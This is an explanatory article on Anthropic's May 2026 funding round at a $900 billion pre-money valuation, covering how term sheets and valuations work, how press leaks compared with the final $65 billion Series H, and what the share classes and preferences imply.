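# Anthropic's May 2026 funding deal at a $900 billion valuation

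## What was agreed, and how such a deal works

On 15 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, had agreed terms to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, not counting the new money. The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital would lead the round and invest at least $2 billion each, according to Quartz's summary of the report. Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced that the round, its Series H, had closed at $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in a share sale that raised $81.3 billion according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

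Former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for Claude by the amount of information its models process. It is a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to balance investors' profit against developing AI for the benefit of humanity, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, raise sums this large mainly to pay for computing. In the three years before the listing, Anthropic spent far more on computing and infrastructure than it took in, and many of its supply contracts oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion. Briefly's *Anthropic raises $30bn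 in latest round, valuing Claude bot maker at $380bn* names researchers' pay, alongside computing, as a reason Anthropic and OpenAI spend cash so fast.

### From first approach to closing

In a private funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors it chooses. Either side can make the first approach, and in this case investors approached Anthropic in April 2026. On 12 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) described the talks as early, with the deal not final and no term sheet agreed. When the Financial Times published its report on 15 May, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had been talking to possible buyers for only two weeks.

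Allocation means deciding who may buy how much. One or more lead investors usually negotiate the price and main terms, and others then join on the same terms. The lawyer Hron (2023) explains in *Negotiating Your First Term Sheet* that a lead sometimes requires the company to raise a minimum amount from others. The lead may want to make room for investors it favours, or to ensure that the company has enough money for its plans. Anthropic's four leads were to contribute at least $8 billion in total, which left up to $22 billion to come from them or from other investors. Anthropic was still in talks with those other investors when the newspaper reported the deal, so allocation continued after the main terms were set.

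A term sheet is a short document that sets out the main terms of an investment before the parties sign binding contracts. American venture investors mostly start from the models of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020) states in its opening paragraph that it is "not a commitment to invest". Only two promises in it bind the company immediately. The company must keep the terms confidential, and it must not look for money elsewhere for a set period (a "no-shop"), typically 45 or 60 days in Hron's experience. The confidentiality promise may help explain why news of a round at this stage tends to come from anonymous sources.

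Parties can be legally bound to negotiate in good faith even when their term sheet is non-binding. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), which NVCA cites in a footnote, the Delaware Supreme Court enforced an agreement to negotiate in good faith in line with a term sheet, although nobody had signed the sheet and every page carried the footer "Non Binding Terms". Courts in some other states have refused to enforce an agreement to agree. Hron notes that even where the duty exists, it usually does not force either party to complete the deal.

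Lawyers then turn the term sheet into contracts. The NVCA set has five main documents: the company's charter, which fixes the rights of the new shares, a purchase agreement for the sale, and separate agreements on investors' rights, resale and voting. While the lawyers draft, the investors carry out due diligence, checking the company's finances and legal position. In the purchase agreement, the company makes formal statements about matters such as its share structure, intellectual property and compliance with the law, and investors may claim damages if a statement proves false. The law firm Orrick acted for Anthropic in the Series H and in every earlier round, according to Orrick's *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H at $965B Post-Money Valuation* (2026). This probably saved time. For later rounds, such as this eighth lettered series, NVCA suggests a much shorter term sheet that refers back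 to the terms of earlier ones.

At the closing, the investors pay and receive their shares. Certain conditions must be met first: satisfactory due diligence, the filing of the new charter, compliance with state securities law and, in some deals, clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. A round can have several closings, with some investors paying later than others.

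The phrase "agreed terms" describes the term-sheet stage. At the time of the Financial Times report, Anthropic and its lead investors had a price and an outline, but the list of buyers was incomplete and the deal had yet to close. Until the parties sign contracts, they can change the price, the amount, the investors' protections or the list of buyers, or drop the deal. Hron observes that parties often renegotiate after signing a term sheet, though the sheet is the reference point for the talks and whoever wants a change has to justify it. Usually the investors ask for the change, because due diligence has turned up something unfavourable. In Anthropic's round, however, the amount raised more than doubled while the valuation before the new money stayed at $900 billion ($965 billion after the round, less the $65 billion raised).

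### Pre-money and post-money valuation

A company's pre-money valuation is the value the parties put on it before adding the new investment. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the investment. The pre-money valuation sets the share price, which determines how much of the company the new investors get.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that Anthropic had 9 billion shares before the round. A pre-money valuation of $900 billion would make each worth $100, so $30 billion would buy 300 million new ones. The company would then have 9.3 billion shares, and the new investors would own 300 million of them, or 3.2%. The invented share count drops out of the calculation:

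share bought = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money)

In the deal that the Financial Times reported, the new investors' share would have been 30/930, or 3.2%. In the round that closed, it was 65/965, or 6.7%. The existing owners therefore gave up about twice as much of the company as the May report implied, at the same price per share. Someone who held 1% before the round would have held about 0.97% after the smaller deal and 0.93% after the larger one.

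Both percentages assume that every dollar bought shares at the round's price. That is less certain for the $65 billion, because it included $15 billion already promised by hyperscalers (companies that run the largest computing centres, such as Amazon and Google). Quartz reported that Google had committed up to $40 billion at a $350 billion valuation. If any of the $15 billion was invested at an earlier, lower price, it bought more shares per dollar, and the true figure is above 6.7%.

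Valuations of this kind normally use a fully diluted count of existing shares, which includes every share that would exist if all options, stock awards and convertible securities became shares. A convertible note, for example, is a loan that can turn into shares, often at a price fixed or capped in advance. In Hron's example, a start-up with a $6 million pre-money valuation that includes a 20% pool of employee options is getting $4.8 million for the rest of the company, which is worse than a $5 million offer that leaves the pool out. The Paypers put Anthropic's value at the end of its first day on Nasdaq at about $1.3 trillion counting only outstanding shares and $1.8 trillion fully diluted.

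Anthropic's earlier announcements of its Series E (Anthropic, 2025), Series F (Anthropic) and Series G (Anthropic, 2026) all gave the post-money valuation. Subtracting the money raised gives the pre-money valuation, and the formula above gives the share of the company sold, again assuming a single price.

| Date | Round | Raised | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Part of company sold |
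|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $58 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $170 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $350 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |

In February, then, $30 billion bought 7.9% of Anthropic. Three months later the same sum would have bought 3.2%.

The two February valuations also explain why coverage of the May deal disagreed about the size of the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's $900 billion valuation would make it more valuable than OpenAI* described the new figure as nearly triple the old one, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Valuation Nears $1 Trillion* said the company was about to nearly triple its value. Both measured from the pre-money figure of $350 billion, which makes the increase 2.6 times. Measured from the post-money figure of $380 billion, the increase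 is 2.4 times, or "more than doubled". When the round closed, Quartz (2026) compared $965 billion with $380 billion and described the increase as almost two and a half times, though it is slightly more. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) specified that the February valuation included the money raised, but a headline like Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* does not make this clear.

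Comparing the two pre-money valuations ($350 billion in February and $900 billion in May) is consistent, and so is comparing the two post-money valuations. But for someone who already owned shares in February, the useful comparison is between February's post-money valuation and May's pre-money valuation. The first is the value of the whole company at the February share price, including the cash raised in that round, and the second is the value of the same company in May before any new investment. If the number of shares barely changed in between, each share was worth about 2.4 times as much in May.

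The same correction applies to valuation increases measured in dollars. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) put the rise at $585 billion in three months, from $380 billion to $965 billion. Of that, $65 billion was new money that investors put in, and the other $520 billion was an increase in the value they placed on the existing company.

### What the investors bought

Investors in private rounds normally buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The most important is the liquidation preference, a right to be paid first if the company is sold or wound up. In the most common version for early rounds, holders can take back what they paid or convert to ordinary shares and take their portion of the proceeds, whichever is more.

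An investor who put $2 billion into the deal as reported in May, on those common terms, would own about 0.2% of Anthropic at a post-money valuation of $930 billion. If another company later bought Anthropic for $300 billion, that stake would bring in roughly $645 million, so the investor would instead claim the preference and recover the full $2 billion, provided that the proceeds covered everyone with an equal or earlier claim. An employee with ordinary shares would have no such choice and would bear the fall in value. If the sale price were above $930 billion, the investor would convert to ordinary shares, because they would be worth more than the $2 billion preference.

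A preferred share is therefore worth more than an ordinary one as long as a bad outcome remains possible, but headline valuations ignore the difference. Strebulaev and Vasconcelos explain in *Why Private VC-Backed Cos. Need A New Valuation Method* that the post-money valuation is the latest price per share multiplied by the number of fully diluted shares, as if all of them carried the newest investors' protections. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used financial terms from legal filings to value each class of shares separately at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above their estimate of fair value, and for 14 companies the excess was more than 100%.

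An average excess of that size would reduce Anthropic's $965 billion valuation to about $650 billion, but this estimate is unreliable because the excess varies with how much protection each company's latest investors obtained. Under the NVCA model, preferred shares convert automatically into ordinary ones when the company makes a large enough public offering, ending the preference. Anthropic was already moving towards a listing in May, so its investors had less reason than most to pay for protection that might soon lapse.

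### Run-rate revenue and the revenue multiple

Investors often judge a valuation by dividing it by the company's revenue. The result, called the revenue multiple, depends heavily on which revenue figure they use.

The usual measure for fast-growing companies is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue over a short period scaled up to a full year. The figure in the May report, about $45 billion, was projected from recent weekly revenue of roughly $865 million. When sales are climbing, run-rate revenue can differ greatly from what a company actually books over a year. Anthropic ended 2025 at a run rate of $9 billion, according to Quartz, but its revenue for the whole year was $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah, because sales were much smaller in the early months. Using a run rate also means assuming that customers will keep buying at the current pace, and customers who pay by use can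 cut back at any time.

The $900 billion valuation was 20 times Anthropic's run rate and 196 times its revenue for the last full year. People who disagree about whether the price was absurd could easily be using different revenue figures. The Irish Times used the run rate when it put Anthropic at around 20 times sales, compared with more than 90 times for the rocket company SpaceX. In February, Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, 27 times the $14 billion run rate it announced the same day, so it had become cheaper by this measure because its run rate grew faster than its valuation in the three months to May.

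## What unnamed sources told the press

Until Anthropic announced its Series H on 28 May 2026, nearly everything the public knew about the round came from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported that in mid-April the company was resisting offers at valuations of about $800 billion or higher. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that by 29 April the company had begun to consider a round valuing it above $900 billion but had not accepted any offer.

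### From an open call to agreed terms

Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares*, a Fortune article of 22 May, reported that Anthropic put out a call for bids in late April, giving investors 48 hours to submit the size of their offers. Clara Vydyanath, who until recently headed investments at Hiive, a marketplace for private-company shares, told Garfinkle that she had never seen a company do this. Companies normally allocate most of a round privately before the wider market hears of it.

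Anthropic could do it because it had far more bidders than it needed, though how many more is hard to know. One unnamed market insider told Garfinkle of $200 billion in demand among ten money managers, and guessed that investors might want to put as much as $1 trillion into $30 billion to $50 billion of shares. That guess deserves little weight, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more, and one buyer can approach several managers. Garfinkle also warns that nobody can measure demand in this market with certainty and that it may be overstated.

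According to The Decoder's *Anthropic approaches $1 trillion valuation as revenue grows fivefold*, the Financial Times reported on 8 May that Anthropic planned to raise up to $50 billion at a valuation of roughly $900 billion and expected to close the round within two months. Dragoneer, General Catalyst and Lightspeed Venture Partners were among the interested investors. Investors may have approached Anthropic first, but Rao, the chief financial officer, had deliberately delayed the round until the company had deals for computing capacity with SpaceX, Google, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud business.

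On 12 May, Bloomberg reported early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of more than $900 billion, not including the investment. There was no term sheet yet, but one of its sources thought the round could close by the end of the month. The same day, *Anthropic is in talks to raise between $30B and $50B* (Isaac, 2026), in the New York Times, gave a valuation of up to $950 billion. The San Francisco news site Hoodline (2026), summarising the Times report, said this was a post-money figure. The two valuations therefore agree, since $900 billion plus $50 billion of new money is $950 billion.

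The amounts are compatible too. Reports in late April gave a maximum of $50 billion, while Bloomberg's figure was a minimum, so Anthropic's plans need not have changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic in talks to raise $30bn at a $900bn valuation* inferred from the April figure that the round had shrunk.

The Financial Times' *Anthropic agrees terms of $30bn funding deal at $900bn valuation* (2026) appeared on the evening of 14 May in New York, already 15 May in Europe. Within about two days, reports of the deal had gone from early talks to agreed terms. According to Quartz, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the deal, who named the four lead investors and gave the minimum of $2 billion from each and the $900 billion pre-money valuation. The deal could close that month, but the terms could still change before the formal announcement. Anthropic and Sequoia declined to comment, and the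 other three lead investors had not responded.

Later reports raised the amount slightly. On 15 May Mint put it at "more than $30 billion", also citing people familiar with the matter. By 23 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to close over US$30 bil round as soon as next week* (Mascarenhas, Torrence and Ghaffary, 2026) had reported that commitments exceeded Anthropic's $30 billion target. Its sources expected each lead investor to put in roughly $2 billion, and said that existing shareholders including Founders Fund and General Catalyst planned to join. Investors were still finalising their commitments. None of these reports gave a figure as high as the final $65 billion.

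### The four lead investors

Sequoia Capital, founded in 1972, is one of California's oldest venture capital firms and was an early backer of Apple and Google. The other three, Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks, are younger firms that invest large sums in technology companies. Altimeter and Dragoneer buy shares in both listed and private companies.

All four already owned part of Anthropic, as its Series G announcement shows, and three had also backed OpenAI. The table combines that announcement with Quartz's account, OpenAI's list of investors in its March 2026 round, and a Fortune (2024) report on OpenAI's October 2024 round.

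| Firm | Part in Anthropic's Series G | Ties to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | Significant investor | Invested in October 2024 and March 2026; its founder, Brad Gerstner, has championed OpenAI in public and hosted its chief executive on his podcast |
| Dragoneer | Co-lead | Invested nearly $3 billion in 2025, and again in March 2026 |
| Greenoaks | Significant investor | None reported |
| Sequoia | Significant investor | Investor since 2021, and again in March 2026 |

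These holdings make the leads' agreement weaker evidence for the price than agreement from new investors would have been. Any investor wants to pay as little as possible for new shares, but a higher price also lets an existing shareholder report a gain on the shares it already has. The leads were still risking at least $8 billion of new money between them, which is a serious test of their belief in the price.

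The three firms that owned OpenAI shares could invest in Anthropic without believing it would beat OpenAI. An investor in both companies can profit if either succeeds, or if the AI market grows enough to support both.

Few investors can put $2 billion into a single company. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks raised about 75% of all venture investment, Mint reported, citing the data firm PitchBook. PitchBook said this concentration had no modern precedent.

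American figures support that estimate. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a report by PitchBook and the NVCA, put the quarter's U.S. total at $267.2 billion, more than double the previous record. The five companies' largest deals were worth $122 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $16 billion and $7 billion, which add up to $195 billion, or 73% of that total.

However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the five companies' share falls to 69%, which is still very high.

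### The comparison with OpenAI

Most coverage of the May deal led with the news that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI, last valued at $852 billion. Bloomberg made the comparison in the first sentence of its 29 April report, and The Decoder put it in the headline of its article on the Financial Times story. The angle was obvious because the two companies were competing for the same customers and investors, and both were preparing to go public. A change in ranking is also easier to grasp than the difference between $380 billion and $900 billion.

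But that comparison was between a pre-money figure and a post-money one. Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI Raises USD 122 Bn to Boost Next Phase of AI* (2026) states that the $852 billion was post-money. Subtracting the $122 billion that investors had committed gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion.

The press compared Anthropic's $900 billion pre-money valuation with OpenAI's $852 billion post-money valuation. This put Anthropic ahead by $48 billion, or 6%, which understated its lead. Anthropic led by $78 billion, or 9%, on post-money valuations ($930 billion against $852 billion), and by $170 billion, or 23%, on pre-money valuations ($900 billion against $730 billion). The pre-money gap is much wider because OpenAI had raised four times as much as the $30 billion in Anthropic's deal.

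Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, OpenAI's post-money valuation would be $817 billion. The ranking also compared a new price for Anthropic with one for OpenAI that investors had agreed to by the end of March, at least six weeks earlier. Anthropic's own price more than doubled between February and May, and nobody knew what investors would have paid for OpenAI in mid-May.

### How far to trust the reports

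Several groups stood to gain from publicity about the round. Anthropic was selling shares, and later bidders could use the news that it had resisted offers at $800 billion as a rough starting point. Anthropic had also told investors that its run-rate revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of June, according to people who spoke to Mascarenhas and colleagues. Existing shareholders and brokers trying to sell Anthropic shares to outsiders benefited from any report of a higher price.

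An investor hoping to lead the round had reason to avoid publicity at first, because it attracts rival bidders. Once the price was settled, a lead investor also stood to gain from publicity, since others commit more readily when they know that prominent firms are investing. This makes it somewhat more likely that the early leaks came from Anthropic's side or from existing shareholders, but the 14 May story could have come from any of them. The reports do not identify their sources, so this is an inference from motive.

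Sources who had a reason to leak did not necessarily have a reason to lie. They could exaggerate investor demand with little risk, because outsiders cannot check it. But a false price would have come to light within weeks, when the round closed, and the reporter would have stopped trusting the source.

The number of articles is a poor guide to how well supported the story was, because Quartz, The Decoder, The Next Web and Hoodline were mostly summarising other outlets. Summarising can also introduce errors. The Next Web named ICONIQ as the leader of the Series G, which GIC and Coatue had led. The Next Web and Hoodline also described the same TechCrunch report differently. One said the new round could be up to $50 billion, and the other said it could exceed $50 billion.

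Reporting by two journalists with separate sources is much better evidence. It can establish that talks are under way, who is leading them and the proposed price, because dozens of people in a large round know these things. On 12 May, for example, Bloomberg reported a pre-money valuation and the New York Times a post-money one. The figures were consistent, which would be unlikely if either had copied the other. Even so, two reporters may unknowingly rely on the same person, or on two people who have read the same document. Bloomberg's 23 May report had its own sources for the four lead investors, but credited the Financial Times with first naming some of the participants.

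For Anthropic's previous round, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026) cited a January Financial Times report that the company would raise about $20 billion at a $350 billion valuation, with GIC and Coatue leading. The round closed two weeks later with those leaders and at that pre-money valuation, but it raised $30 billion. One earlier case is weak evidence, but leaks about price are likely to be more reliable than leaks about size, because the company and its lead investors fix the price early, while the total depends on how many other investors join and how much the company accepts from each. The May reports fit this pattern, as they were right about the $900 billion valuation but wrong about the $30 billion raise.

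None of the reports described the rights attached to the new shares, such as the liquidation preference, which are among the most important terms of the deal. Side agreements were equally unclear. An investor that also supplies a company, as Google and Amazon supply Anthropic, may accept a high share price because it expects to earn the money back in sales, and readers cannot tell this from the valuation alone.

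The clearest error came from money Google had already promised. The Financial Times reported that big technology companies were not expected to take part, according to Quartz, and a week later Mascarenhas and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether Google and Amazon would. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google did contribute several billion dollars, as part of a commitment it had announced earlier. The Financial Times's sources may have meant that Google and Amazon were making no new pledges. A negotiator for Sequoia or Altimeter would not necessarily have known that Anthropic planned to count Google's earlier promise towards the total.

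## What the company announced and what the share records show

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round, as the Financial Times had reported. Capital Group, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, GIC, ICONIQ and XN were co-leads. Coatue and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, had led the Series G in February. Anthropic's list of other significant investors included Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Baillie Gifford, which manage savings for the general public, and the private equity firm Blackstone.

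The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested, but Anthropic did not disclose how much. AI processors need a lot of memory, and Anthropic expected its relationships with the three companies to help it expand its computing capacity. Like Google and Amazon, they can also gain from Anthropic's growth through sales, so their participation is weaker evidence that the shares were worth the price than a fund's would be.

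The $65 billion included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already committed. Amazon had announced its $5 billion share in April, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic did not say who provided the other $10 billion. Google is the most likely source, since Bloomberg reported that it put in several billion dollars under an earlier commitment.

### The reported deal and the final one

| Term | Reported by the Financial Times | Announced on 28 May |
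|---|---|---|
| Lead investors | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | The same four |
| Investment by each lead | At least $2 billion | Not disclosed |
| Pre-money valuation | $900 billion | $900 billion ($965 billion less $65 billion) |
| Amount raised | $30 billion | $65 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $930 billion (by addition) | $965 billion |
| Large technology companies | Not expected to take part | $15 billion from earlier commitments |
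| Run-rate revenue | About $45 billion | More than $47 billion |

The lead investors' combined minimum of $8 billion would have been 27% of a $30 billion round, but it was 12% of the larger final round. Unless they invested far more than the minimum, most of the money came from firms that accepted a price others had negotiated.

Bloomberg's sources had expected two existing shareholders, General Catalyst and Founders Fund, to join the deal. Anthropic's list of significant investors included General Catalyst but not Founders Fund. The list was incomplete, so Founders Fund may have invested a smaller amount or dropped out.

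### Why the round grew

Anthropic did not explain the increase. It said it would spend the money on safety research, computing capacity and products, but it could have said the same of a $30 billion round. Fortune (2026) came closest to an explanation in a 1 June article that described "relentless demand" for the Series H. Strong demand would explain why Anthropic could sell more shares, but not why it did so instead of raising the price.

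Anthropic's earlier rounds had also grown. It reportedly set out to raise $5 billion in its 2025 Series F, then doubled the target because of strong demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. It raised $13 billion. The Series G also ended up larger than first reported.

Part of the increase in May might also have come from a change in what the total covered, because the $30 billion reported in mid-May probably left out the hyperscalers' $15 billion. Without that money, the final round was $50 billion, the upper limit the Financial Times had reported on 8 May. If so, other investors put in $20 billion more than was reported in mid-May, and the remaining $15 billion of the increase was money that hyperscalers had promised earlier.

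### Four classes of shares

Anthropic's announcement omitted the price per share and the rights attached to the shares. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists both on its page *Anthropic stock*. Forge divides the Series H into four classes, all dated 28 May.

| Class | Number of shares | Price per share | Price after the September split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | 70,096,048 | $589.01 | $58.90 | $41.29 billion |
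| H-2 | 30,907,511 | $589.01 | $58.90 | $18.20 billion |
| H-3 | 92,764,719 | $20.93 | $2.09 | $1.94 billion |
| H-4 | 70,655,961 | $50.48 | $5.05 | $3.57 billion |
| All four | 264,424,239 | | | $65.00 billion |

The fourth column reflects a 10-for-1 share split on 17 September 2026, reported by Protos. The split turned 1 million Series H shares bought at $589.01 each into 10 million at $58.90 each, with the same total value. Forge was still showing pre-split prices at the end of October, so anyone comparing them with prices from the stock market listing has to divide them by ten first.

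The H-1 and H-2 shares come to about $59.5 billion, and the H-3 and H-4 shares to about $5.5 billion. The total is $65.0 billion, within half a million dollars of the amount Anthropic announced. The match could mean that Forge adjusted its numbers to fit the announcement, but the Series E makes this less likely. Its two classes dated March 2025 add up to $4.5 billion, while Anthropic announced $3.5 billion. The Series F and Series G classes do add up to the announced totals.

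Forge estimates valuations from company charters but does not independently verify its information. Amazon's accounts provide a separate check on the price. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion to reflect the prices in Anthropic's funding rounds, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Forge's price per Anthropic share rose by $329.87 between the Series G and the Series H, from $259.14 to $589.01. If Amazon's shares rose by the same amount, it held about 153 million of them.

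INDmoney reports that Amazon valued the same holding at $92.5 billion in its June filing. At $589.01 per share, that would be 157 million shares. The two estimates differ by less than 3%, which is good evidence that Amazon was using the prices on Forge's page.

Forge lists the same price and financial rights for H-1 and H-2, so the two may differ in voting rights. Amazon's preferred shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of non-voting ordinary shares as mainly strategic business partners.

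### Old notes at old prices

An H-1 share cost 28 times as much as an H-3 share created on the same day. The most likely explanation is that H-3 and H-4 are for investors who bought convertible notes years earlier that fixed much lower share prices in advance.

The best evidence is an amendment to the S-1 that Anthropic filed in November. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), it gives conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 for Amazon's and Google's notes, depending on the year of the investment. These match the post-split H-3 and H-4 prices to the cent. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* gives the same prices and links them to the notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024.

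Earlier rounds fit this explanation. Forge also lists classes priced at $20.93 in the Series E, F and G, when new investors paid $56.09, $140.97 and $259.14 respectively. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that some of its notes had become preferred shares around the time of the Series G. The H-4 price of $50.48 is 90% of the Series E price, and convertible notes commonly convert at a similar discount to the next round's price.

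The link between the notes and these two classes is an inference from matching prices, but a strong one, because two unrelated prices would be very unlikely to match both conversion prices by chance.

It is less clear whether Anthropic issued all the H-3 and H-4 shares in May or only created them for later use. A charter can authorise shares long before anyone receives them. At the Series H price, the 163.4 million H-3 and H-4 shares would have been worth $96.3 billion. Amazon valued all its Anthropic preferred shares at $92.5 billion in June, so it cannot have received all of the new shares by then. Google may have received some, but Amazon still held notes that it valued at $97.9 billion.

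In October, Amazon held $6.2 billion of convertible notes, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. That figure must be the amount originally lent, since the shares Amazon could receive for the notes were worth far more. A 12% limit on Amazon's ownership helps explain why it had not converted everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the notes "de facto converted". Some were still legally loans, but the phrase fairly describes their economic effect, because nobody would ask for a loan back at face value when it could become shares worth many times as much.

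If the inference is right, the $65 billion overstates the new cash. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon invested $8.0 billion in notes between 2023 and 2025. Converting such notes into shares brings in no new money because the investor has already paid. Anthropic would then have raised at most $59.5 billion from new share sales in the Series H, the amount for H-1 and H-2.

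It is also unclear whether the hyperscalers' $15 billion includes the $5.5 billion in old notes. Other investors put in $50 billion if it does and $44.5 billion if it doesn't. Either amount is well above the $30 billion reported in mid-May, so demand from these investors accounts for a large part of the increase.

Google reportedly committed its money at the Series G valuation, when shares cost $259.14, but none of the Series H classes has that price. Either Google paid the full $589.01, or its investment took a form that Forge's four classes do not show.

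The cheap shares also affect the estimate that new investors bought 6.7% of Anthropic, because that estimate assumes a single price. Dividing the post-money valuation by $589.01 gives a fully diluted total of about 1,638 million shares. The 101 million H-1 and H-2 shares were 6.2% of that total. Including H-3 and H-4 raises the figure to 16.1%, but if those shares came from old notes, their holders had been entitled to them for years. For an existing shareholder, 6.2% is the better estimate of what Anthropic sold in May.

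### What the shares entitle investors to

According to Forge Global, all four classes have a 1x liquidation preference, are non-participating and carry a 6% non-cumulative dividend. Each share can convert into one ordinary share.

Under a 1x non-participating preference, the common kind, investors either take back what they paid or convert to common shares. Holders of participating shares would get their money back first and then also share in what was left.

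The dividend would be $35.34 a year on each H-1 share, but investors receive it only if the board declares it. It is non-cumulative, so investors lose the dividend for any year in which the board does not declare one. With a cumulative dividend, they would typically be owed $70.68 a share after two years without payment.

Suppose an investor bought about 1.7 million H-1 shares for $1 billion, and another company then bought Anthropic for $200 billion. For simplicity, assume that Anthropic had no debts, all the notes had become shares and employees paid nothing to exercise their options.

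Investors would ask for their money back if they had paid more per share than an ordinary share would now fetch. These would be the buyers of H-1, H-2 and most of both Series F and Series G, who had paid $101.8 billion in total. The remaining $98.2 billion would go to the other 1,333 million shares, at about $74 each. Without preferences, every share would receive $122.

The investor would therefore get back the full $1 billion, whereas converting to ordinary shares would bring in only about $125 million. An employee would receive $74 per ordinary share, about 40% less than in an equal division, because recent investors' preferences would be paid first. A holder of H-3 shares would convert, since $74 is three and a half times the $20.93 those shares cost.

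This also explains why old notes need their own share classes. If the notes had converted into H-1 shares, someone who had paid $20.93 a share would have been entitled to $589.01 a share before ordinary shareholders received anything. The total preference for the H-3 and H-4 shares would have been $96.3 billion instead of $5.5 billion.

The Series H investors would have recovered their money even if Anthropic had sold for about 88% less than its $965 billion valuation, assuming it had no debts to repay first. Forge lists a 1x preference for every preferred class since 2021 and ranks the classes equally. It puts the total raised through them at $118.15 billion, so a sale that left that much after debts would repay every preferred investor.

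In a listing, the preference would normally lapse. After the split, the investor in this example would have about 17 million shares. At $70, the bottom of the price range that Anthropic set in November, those shares would be worth $1.19 billion. If the shares had listed at $40 and the preferred shares had still converted, the holding would have been worth $680 million, and the investor would have had no right to recover the rest.

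Investors sometimes accept a high valuation in exchange for stronger protection, such as the right to take back twice what they paid. Forge's record shows nothing of this kind in the Series H, whose terms match those of Anthropic's first round in 2021, so the investors do not seem to have agreed to $900 billion because of an unusually generous preference. But Forge's summary might not show other protections, such as a promise of extra shares if the company later listed at a low price.

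### Why the valuation rose faster than the share price

Between February and May, Anthropic's post-money valuation rose by a factor of 2.54, from $380 billion to $965 billion. The price per share rose by a factor of only 2.27, from $259.14 to $589.01. The difference comes from an increase in the number of shares, estimated here by dividing each post-money valuation by the pre-split share price.

| Round | Price per share | Post-money valuation | Implied number of shares |
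|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $56.09 | $61.5 billion | 1,096 million |
| Series F, September 2025 | $140.97 | $183 billion | 1,298 million |
| Series G, February 2026 | $259.14 | $380 billion | 1,466 million |
| Series H, May 2026 | $589.01 | $965 billion | 1,638 million |

The number of shares grew by 172 million, or 11.7%, in the three months to May, and 2.27 multiplied by 1.117 is 2.54. The H-1 and H-2 shares account for 101 million of the increase. The other 71 million or so probably include share awards to employees and shares promised to holders of newer notes.

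That remainder is too small to include the 163.4 million H-3 and H-4 shares. Unless many other shares were removed from the count at the same time, either February's fully diluted total already included most of the H-3 and H-4 shares, or Anthropic left most of them out of May's total. If they came from notes sold years earlier, one would expect February's total to include them, since a fully diluted count normally includes convertible securities.

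At the May price, Series G shares were worth 2.27 times what investors had paid for them in February. The multiple would have been 2.4 if the number of shares had not changed.

The gap between valuation growth and share price growth widens over longer periods. In the just under 15 months from the Series E to the Series H, Anthropic's post-money valuation grew 15.7-fold, while its share price grew 10.5-fold.

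## What the filed accounts showed about revenue and profit

In May 2026, the public case for Anthropic's valuation rested on run-rate revenue and a few leaked projections. Outsiders could not compare these with filed accounts until 26 October, when Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. That version covered the period to 30 June. Amendments added the third quarter on 2 November and a more recent run rate on 10 November.

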